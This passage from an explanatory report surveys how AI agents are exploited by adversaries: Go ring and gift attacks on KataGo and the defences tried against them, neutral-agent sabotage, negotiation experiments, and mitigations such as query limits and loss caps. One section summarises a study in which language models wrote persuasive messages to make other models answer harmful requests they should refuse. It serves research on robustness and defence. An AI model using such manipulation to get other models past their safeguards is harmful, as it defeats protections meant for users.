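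Size helped more when the models also trained on examples of successful attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to improve, but each example took more computation. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker benefited more at every size tested. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that very large models might eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend.

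These attacks used text that no ordinary customer would write, so they are only weak evidence about exploitation through real trades and legal moves. They are consistent with the evidence from games that a system can be generally capable and still easy to exploit. In Go, extra search made KataGo harder to beat, but it could still be exploited.

### Does the opponent need to be more capable than the victim?

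*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) measured how the capability gap between two language models affects the chances that one can manipulate the other. In over 600 pairings, one model wrote messages to persuade another to answer harmful requests it was supposed to refuse. The researchers compared the success rates with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

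More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target's score was higher than the attacker's. For any one target, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve as the gap between the two scores changed. Attackers usually succeeded when they scored far above the target and usually failed when they scored far below it, so small differences mattered most between those extremes. Attackers' success was more closely related to their scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than to their scores in science and mathematics.

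The same results suggest that an agent can become easier to exploit without changing, because stronger opponents keep appearing. Manheim similarly says that older and slower systems become more vulnerable as people discover new methods.

Four early versions of Meta's Llama were much harder to manipulate than their scores on general capability tests predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. The study measured success at making a model break its rules, and a model that resists this may still accept a bad price.

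Bargaining experiments come closer to measuring exploitation for profit. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in simulated supply-chain negotiations. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $824 as the buyer, while GPT-5-mini made $562 when they switched roles. GPT-5.2 also did better as the seller.

But differences between leading models from separate developers could be just as large. When Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max bargained with each other, Gemini made $587 as the seller and Qwen made $315. Gemini also did better than GPT-5.2 in that role, by $843 to $711. Some models were consistently more generous to buyers, so part of the apparent gap in capability may be a difference in bargaining habits.

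The effect of a gap can also depend on which side has the weaker model. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that negotiating ability increased with model size, but that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller altered the average price reduction by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer altered it by up to 14.9 points. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so newer ones may not show the same imbalance.

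Manheim expects the agent with the more accurate model of the other side to win. But Cosentino and colleagues found in bargaining experiments that accuracy alone is not enough. In one set of tests, they told the seller's agent about the buyer's priorities but the buyer's agent nothing about the seller's. The buyer's score rose by 0.07, and the seller's fell slightly.

An opponent can also make up for a lack of general capability by training against its victim. Weaker opponents often fail without this practice, which can run to thousands of games. The programs that beat KataGo were worse at Go than human amateurs. Piche and colleagues' Qwen-2.5-7B learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a model with many times more weights. The attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' study, by contrast, did not train against their targets, but followed fixed methods and had up to 25 attempts.

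### What changes with more than two parties?

Each added player makes the others harder to predict. In Texas hold'em, going from two players to three multiplies the number of possible deals by about 900. Manheim argues that betting is the greater difficulty, because each player has to consider what the others know and how they will interpret its bets.

Extra players can also remove the protection of an equilibrium strategy. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If everyone chooses at random with equal chances, nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, and all three average 0. But if two of them secretly agree to show the same side, chosen at random each round, the third player is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 per round, even though it is still playing the equilibrium strategy.

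A third party can even defeat a victim without competing against it. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents to damage or delay a victim in *StarCraft II* and a driving simulator. These agents controlled neutral units or vehicles that shared the victim's surroundings but took no direct part in its task.

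| Victim's task | Success without the attack | Success with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large machine against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Driving on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| Crossing an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The victims kept their existing strategies. The opponents couldn't see the victims' rewards or the whole game, so they estimated how well they were doing from what they could see. These figures don't separate the effect of well-chosen moves from the effect of having more units or vehicles in the way. Neutral vehicles moving at random might also have caused some failures.

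Peng and colleagues found that the attack usually worked better with more opposing agents. This supports the idea that more parties make exploitation easier, but the extra agents also gave the opponent control over more of the situation. Opponents took longer to train against the victim whose eight-soldier task was relatively easy than against victims with harder tasks. That fits Manheim's claim about complex systems, since a victim with little margin for error is easier to push into failure.

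The neutral agents in these experiments earned their reward by making the victim fail. In a market, a third party would also need a way to profit from the failure, such as buying shares cheaply from a fund that has to sell.

More parties can also help a victim. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model of such forced sales, traders hold the price up by competing to buy back before each other. The method used against Timber Hill worked only in a market with few other participants. The number of parties therefore matters less than whether they work together or compete for the same profit.

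### Which conditions make exploitation easier?

Manheim's first claim fits the evidence best if a complex system is one where an opponent can create many situations that the victim's model handles badly. His point about simple agents is less well supported, because capable agents have lost to much weaker opponents that trained against them. The runner's results partly support his claim about sophisticated agents, but no experiment here measured whether such agents generally suffer larger losses.

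In the table, evidence is strong when several experiments in different settings agree, moderate when it comes from one good experiment or several less direct ones, and weak when it comes from a calculation or a comparison with other likely explanations.

| Condition | Effect on exploitation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| There are more possible situations, but the opponent can't choose among them | Slightly easier | Weak: Model 3.1 and proofs about strategies that people rarely play |
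| The opponent can bring about the victim's worst cases | Much easier | Strong: Go, simulated robots and markets |
| The opponent controls more of the victim's inputs | Probably easier | Weak: Gleave and colleagues compared only two kinds of body |
| The victim trains longer with a method designed to approach an equilibrium | Harder | Moderate: Dewey and colleagues measured a large fall, but only as a lower bound |
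| The victim is a larger model without training against attacks | Depends on the task | Moderate: Howe and colleagues found mixed results with artificial text |
| The opponent is more capable than the victim | Easier | Moderate: over 600 pairings by Panfilov and colleagues, plus bargaining experiments |
| The opponent can train against a frozen victim | Easier, even for a weaker opponent | Strong: Go, simulated robots and language models |
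| Several parties work together against the victim | Easier | Moderate: Peng and colleagues tested two simulators, but the extra agents also gave the opponent more control |
| Several parties compete to exploit the victim | Harder | Weak: a model of forced sales and the conditions in the Timber Hill case |

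## Can a victim be made hard to exploit?

A defender has better conditions in Go than in most real problems. The best programs play far better than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and the developers know which weakness to remove first. A novice can quickly learn to defend against the ring attack, so a superhuman program should be able to learn it too.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against this attack. They wanted a program that doesn't make mistakes a human could easily correct, and that an opponent trained with little compute can't reliably beat. None of the defences achieved this, although they made attacks harder.

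### Training on known attacks

The first defence, which KataGo's developers had already started using, was to begin some of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions with a ring on the board. These made up 0.08% of self-play games from December 2022, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring.

After a year of this training, KataGo no longer lost to the original ring-building opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the defended program, using 8% of the compute that went into the defence, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. It still won by capturing a ring, but the ring had a slightly different shape.

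They also found a new weakness they call the gift attack. The opponent gets KataGo to play a stone that lets the opponent capture two. Normally, KataGo could then capture one stone in return. But Go forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position, and the opponent sets things up so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the opponent's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives the list of moves the rule forbids. The gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule, and a human would not offer the stones.

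The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits per move, even though this version is already superhuman at 64 visits. It won much less often when KataGo searched more deeply.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to its training. By May, the ring opponent's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift opponent's had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games against the May version at 4,096 visits. Because they started from an existing ring-building opponent, training it took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the May version.

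### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers added new attacks as people found them. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues set up a regular contest between a victim and an opponent, starting with the undefended KataGo and the original ring-building opponent. In each round:

1. The victim trained until it stopped improving against the latest opponent. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that opponent and the rest against itself, to keep up its general skill.
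2. The opponent then trained against a frozen copy of the improved victim.

At 256 visits, the victim was soon winning over 95% of games against each opponent it trained on, and it stayed resistant to earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, even though these opponents were very weak players.

The opponent from the ninth round, which the victim never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training took 26% as much compute as the victim's. The researchers trained another opponent that had never played the victims from the first eight rounds. With 5% of the victim's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits.

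That second opponent leaves many of its own stones open to capture and gets the victim to build a ring containing "bamboo joints", each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. The pairs are normally very hard to separate. The opponent eventually threatens to cut one joint. The victim fills the gap to keep its stones connected, and the opponent captures the whole ring on the next move. The victim could have prevented this by capturing almost any of the opponent's exposed stones.

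All nine opponents also used rings, but varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the small group inside it. To a human these are all the same attack, and the same defence works against each. The victims seem to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea.

### A different kind of network

Wu suggested that KataGo misjudges rings because its network is convolutional, with each layer passing information only between neighbouring points. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can pass information between any two parts of the board in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from scratch through self-play, and estimate that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits.

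The original ring-building opponent won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, without further training. After more training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This is good evidence that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, which can leave unusual positions unexplored.

However, the transformer was a less demanding test than the other two defences. KataGo's 2022 network had received nearly 40 times as much training, and Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might do better. The attack also needed 409 GPU-days of extra training, compared with the 563 used to train the transformer itself.

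*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The network plays better than a similar convolutional network, and it significantly reduced the ring attack's average success rate from 70.44%. According to Tseng and colleagues, the test used positions from the original attack. The test therefore measured resistance to a known attack, and an opponent trained against the new network would probably do better.

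### What the defences achieved

The table compares the main results. The last column shows the total compute used to train the opponent, including the earlier versions it was built on, as a share of the victim's training compute.

| Victim | Opponent | Victim's visits | Opponent's wins | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
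| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round victim | Ninth-round opponent | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round victim | Bamboo-joint attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine-round victim | Bamboo-joint attack | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

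The defended programs lost less often than the original KataGo, especially when they searched deeply. Eight times as much search cut the bamboo-joint attack's win rate from 81% to 4%. Extra search is a useful defence that requires no retraining, but this much takes about eight times as much computation per move. It worked less well against the strongest opponents, and the defended programs needed more search to beat them than to beat copies of themselves.

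An opponent's low win rate against deep search also doesn't prove that the victim is safe. The bamboo-joint opponent had stopped improving when its training ended, but the original ring-building opponent also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat deep search.

Each fix took much less compute than the attack that followed it. Over the nine rounds, the victim's training took 282 GPU-days and the opponent's took 5,114, or 18 times as much. A developer who sees an attack can therefore remove it with little compute. But the opponent needs only one attack that still works, and it can look for one after the victim's training has finished. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage.

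The nine-round defence also seems to have made the victim worse at ordinary Go. The undefended KataGo it started from won 66% of games against the defended version when both used 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 rating points.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. The KataGo project's training page lists a large new network that began generating self-play games in April 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says KataGo has since released a transformer network that misreads complicated fights less often. Neither page includes results against ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was vulnerable, so the change of design is not enough reason to think the weakness is gone.

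In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 观察者网, he won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. He had five hours for that game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. His win looks like ordinary strong play with a head start and doesn't show whether KataGo is still exploitable.

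### Training against a population

In the nine-round defence, each new opponent trained against only the latest victim. Other methods keep a collection of strategies and look for weaknesses in the whole collection. The best-known is called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO:

1. Start with one or a few strategies.
2. Play them against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game and calculate its equilibrium, which is a mixture of the strategies found so far.
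4. Train a best response to that mixture and add it to the collection.
5. Repeat until the new best response no longer gains anything.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the collection starts with "always rock", which has an exploitability of 1. The best response is "always paper". Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of these two strategies is to play paper every time, which still has an exploitability of 1. The best response to that is "always scissors". With all three in the collection, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and exploitability falls to 0. PSRO avoids the cycling of plain self-play because it keeps the old strategies.

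The example also shows that exploitability may not fall steadily. A developer who stopped after adding paper would have done twice the work without making the model any less exploitable.

DeepMind used a related method, league training, for AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the computer game *StarCraft II*. The main agents play against each other and against saved copies of earlier agents. Other agents, called exploiters, train only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The main agents must then learn to counter whatever the exploiters find.

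Training can also include choosing the situation. Samvelyan describes MAESTRO, a method that picks the opponent and the environment together. An agent might cope with an opponent in one environment and lose to it in another.

Tseng and colleagues consider population methods promising but did not test them in Go. The computation required is a serious obstacle, because each new member of the population must be trained separately. The opponents in the nine-round defence took an average of 568 GPU-days each. At that rate, a population of 100 would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than the roughly 41,500 used for the May 2024 version of KataGo. Many of the 100 might also use small variations on the same ring.

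A victim can also be trained towards an equilibrium without a population. Tseng and colleagues point to a method that has found approximate equilibrium strategies for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree 10^175 times larger than Go's. Go's size alone is therefore no reason to give up on such methods.

### Training against opponents that want to win

In Go, an opponent trained to hurt the victim will play the same way as one trained to win. In trade or teamwork, the two can play differently, because an opponent can hurt the victim by leaving both of them worse off. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. Self-sabotage makes ordinary adversarial training useless in many such games.

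The table shows a simple game of this kind, in which both players receive the same payoff.

| Victim's move | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner trained to minimise the victim's payoff will always play E. The victim can do nothing about this, so it learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues therefore allow the partner to use only strategies that would be a best response to something the victim might do, which rules out E. If the victim always plays A, the partner can still play D, because D is a best response to B. The victim then learns to play A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 against any such partner.

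Their method, rational policy gradient, gives the partner a trainer. The partner's only objective is to earn as much as it can when playing with the trainer. The trainer calculates how its own moves will change the partner's next step of learning, and chooses moves that will teach the partner habits that hurt the victim. After training, the researchers discard the trainer.

They first used the method to attack agents in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together in a small kitchen. An agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the new partner. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to move round each other clockwise, but the partner moved anticlockwise. An ordinary adversarial partner in this kitchen would sabotage the cooking.

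They also used the method to train victims to resist attacks. In the test below, two agents collected red and green coins without seeing each other's position, and earned a point when they matched colours. One attack was designed to lower the victim's reward, and the other to maximise the victim's regret compared with another agent playing with the same partner.

| How the victim trained | Reward in training | Under the low-reward attack | Under the regret attack |
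|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| New method, against low-reward partners | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| New method, against regret-maximising partners | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The self-play victim did well except against a partner that looked for situations another agent could have handled. The last victim gave up a little of its normal reward but lost very little under either attack. A better attack might do more damage, so these figures do not measure exploitability exactly. The low-reward attack also did not find weaknesses consistently, so a high score against it is weak evidence of safety.

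One version of the method took roughly six times as long as self-play, and Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the method always finds rational strategies. In zero-sum games it has the same objective as ordinary adversarial training, so it doesn't solve the problem in Go. It seems more useful for agents that bargain, because a buyer would learn nothing from a seller who refuses every deal. But the partner in *Overcooked* also scored only 4.6, whereas a real exploiter would look for a strategy that hurts the victim and benefits the exploiter.

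### Choosing between several models at random

Retraining is expensive, so the owner of a model may prefer to change how it is used. One option is to keep several models and pick one at random for each game or trade.

Suppose an owner has two programs with different weaknesses. The first loses 90% of games to one trick and 10% to another, and the second program's results are reversed. If the owner picks a program at random before each game, either trick wins only 50% of the time. But if the opponent can tell from the opening moves which program it is facing, it can choose the right trick and win 90% of games.

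Choosing among programs at random also doesn't help if they share a weakness. The ninth-round opponent beat the victims from all the earlier rounds as well as the last one. Replacing a program with newer versions can fail for the same reason. Tseng and colleagues trained one ring-building opponent over several months against a series of KataGo's regular updates. It could beat every version with that network design until the developers added its positions to KataGo's training.

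Switching among programs from different developers offers more protection. The original ring-building opponent almost always beat KataGo but won only 2.5% to 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the transformer. If a Go server picked one of the four at random for each game, the opponent would win about 27% of games. The protection might not last, because all four misjudge rings and an opponent could train against the whole group. The server would also have to use weaker programs for most games.

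### Keeping the model secret and limiting queries

The Go opponents trained by querying the victim's network, so a private model is harder to attack. Roughly half of the 600 positions they examined before each move required a query. An opponent that makes 100 moves in a game therefore needs about 30,000 queries, while an honest player needs only 250 to review a 250-move game. A limit of 5,000 queries a day would let the player review 20 games a day but wouldn't cover one of the opponent's training games.

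An opponent can train with fewer queries by not looking ahead, or it can spread its queries over many accounts. Still, losing access to the victim does seem to weaken it. When the bamboo-joint opponent played without search, and so without querying the victim, its win rate fell from 81% to 13%, though part of this drop must come from losing the ability to plan at all.

Keeping old versions of the victim secret may also help. The ninth-round opponent had trained against every earlier victim and won 59% of games against the last one at 4,096 visits. Two opponents without access to the earlier victims won only 4% and 5%. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an attacker without those earlier versions may struggle to exploit the final victim when it searches deeply. But the ninth-round opponent had also used three to five times as much compute as the other two.

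Secrecy offers little protection against an attack that somebody has already found elsewhere. FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source, and people have beaten both with ring attacks. Query limits don't stop attacks that take few queries to find, either. The traders who exploited Timber Hill needed only a few trades to see how its program reacted.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to help. KataGo's developers learned about new kinds of ring from Go players and about the gift attack from Tseng and colleagues. The owner of a private model has to pay people to look for weaknesses, or wait until an opponent uses one.

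### Stopping when losses repeat

An owner can also accept that the model has weak cases and limit the losses from each one. The two Norwegian traders made about 399,000 kroner from Timber Hill in 72 instances. If the firm had stopped trading automatically with each of them after five losing instances, it would have lost only about 55,000 kroner. To do that, it would have had to recognise that the trades were connected.

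It is hard to stop exploiters without turning away ordinary customers who happen to do well. Suppose an ordinary customer beats a dealer in 40% of trades and an exploiter in 90%. If the dealer stops trading with anyone who beats it five times in a row, an exploiter gets about seven trades on average, but the dealer also turns away 46% of ordinary customers within 100 trades. If the dealer waits for ten losses in a row, an exploiter gets about 19 trades, and the dealer turns away fewer than 1% of ordinary customers over the same 100 trades.

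An exploiter who knows the rule can break the victim's run of losses by deliberately losing a small trade. A limit on the total amount lost is harder to avoid. It should stop new trades without forcing the owner to sell what it already holds, since other traders can profit from a forced sale.

Loss limits work poorly when results arrive late. Zillow bought thousands of homes before it knew what they would sell for. A limit on the number of unsold homes would have taken effect sooner, but it would also have reduced Zillow's profit when prices were rising faster than it expected.

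A limit for each customer or each agent also fails when an opponent uses the same trick only once on each victim. In an earlier example, an opponent spent $500 on a trick that took $2 from each of 10,000 agents. If the agents reported their results to the developer, and the developer stopped such deals once total losses reached $1,000, the opponent would make $500 instead of $19,500. The owners would have to let the developer see their deals, and the developer would need a way to tell that the deals were bad.
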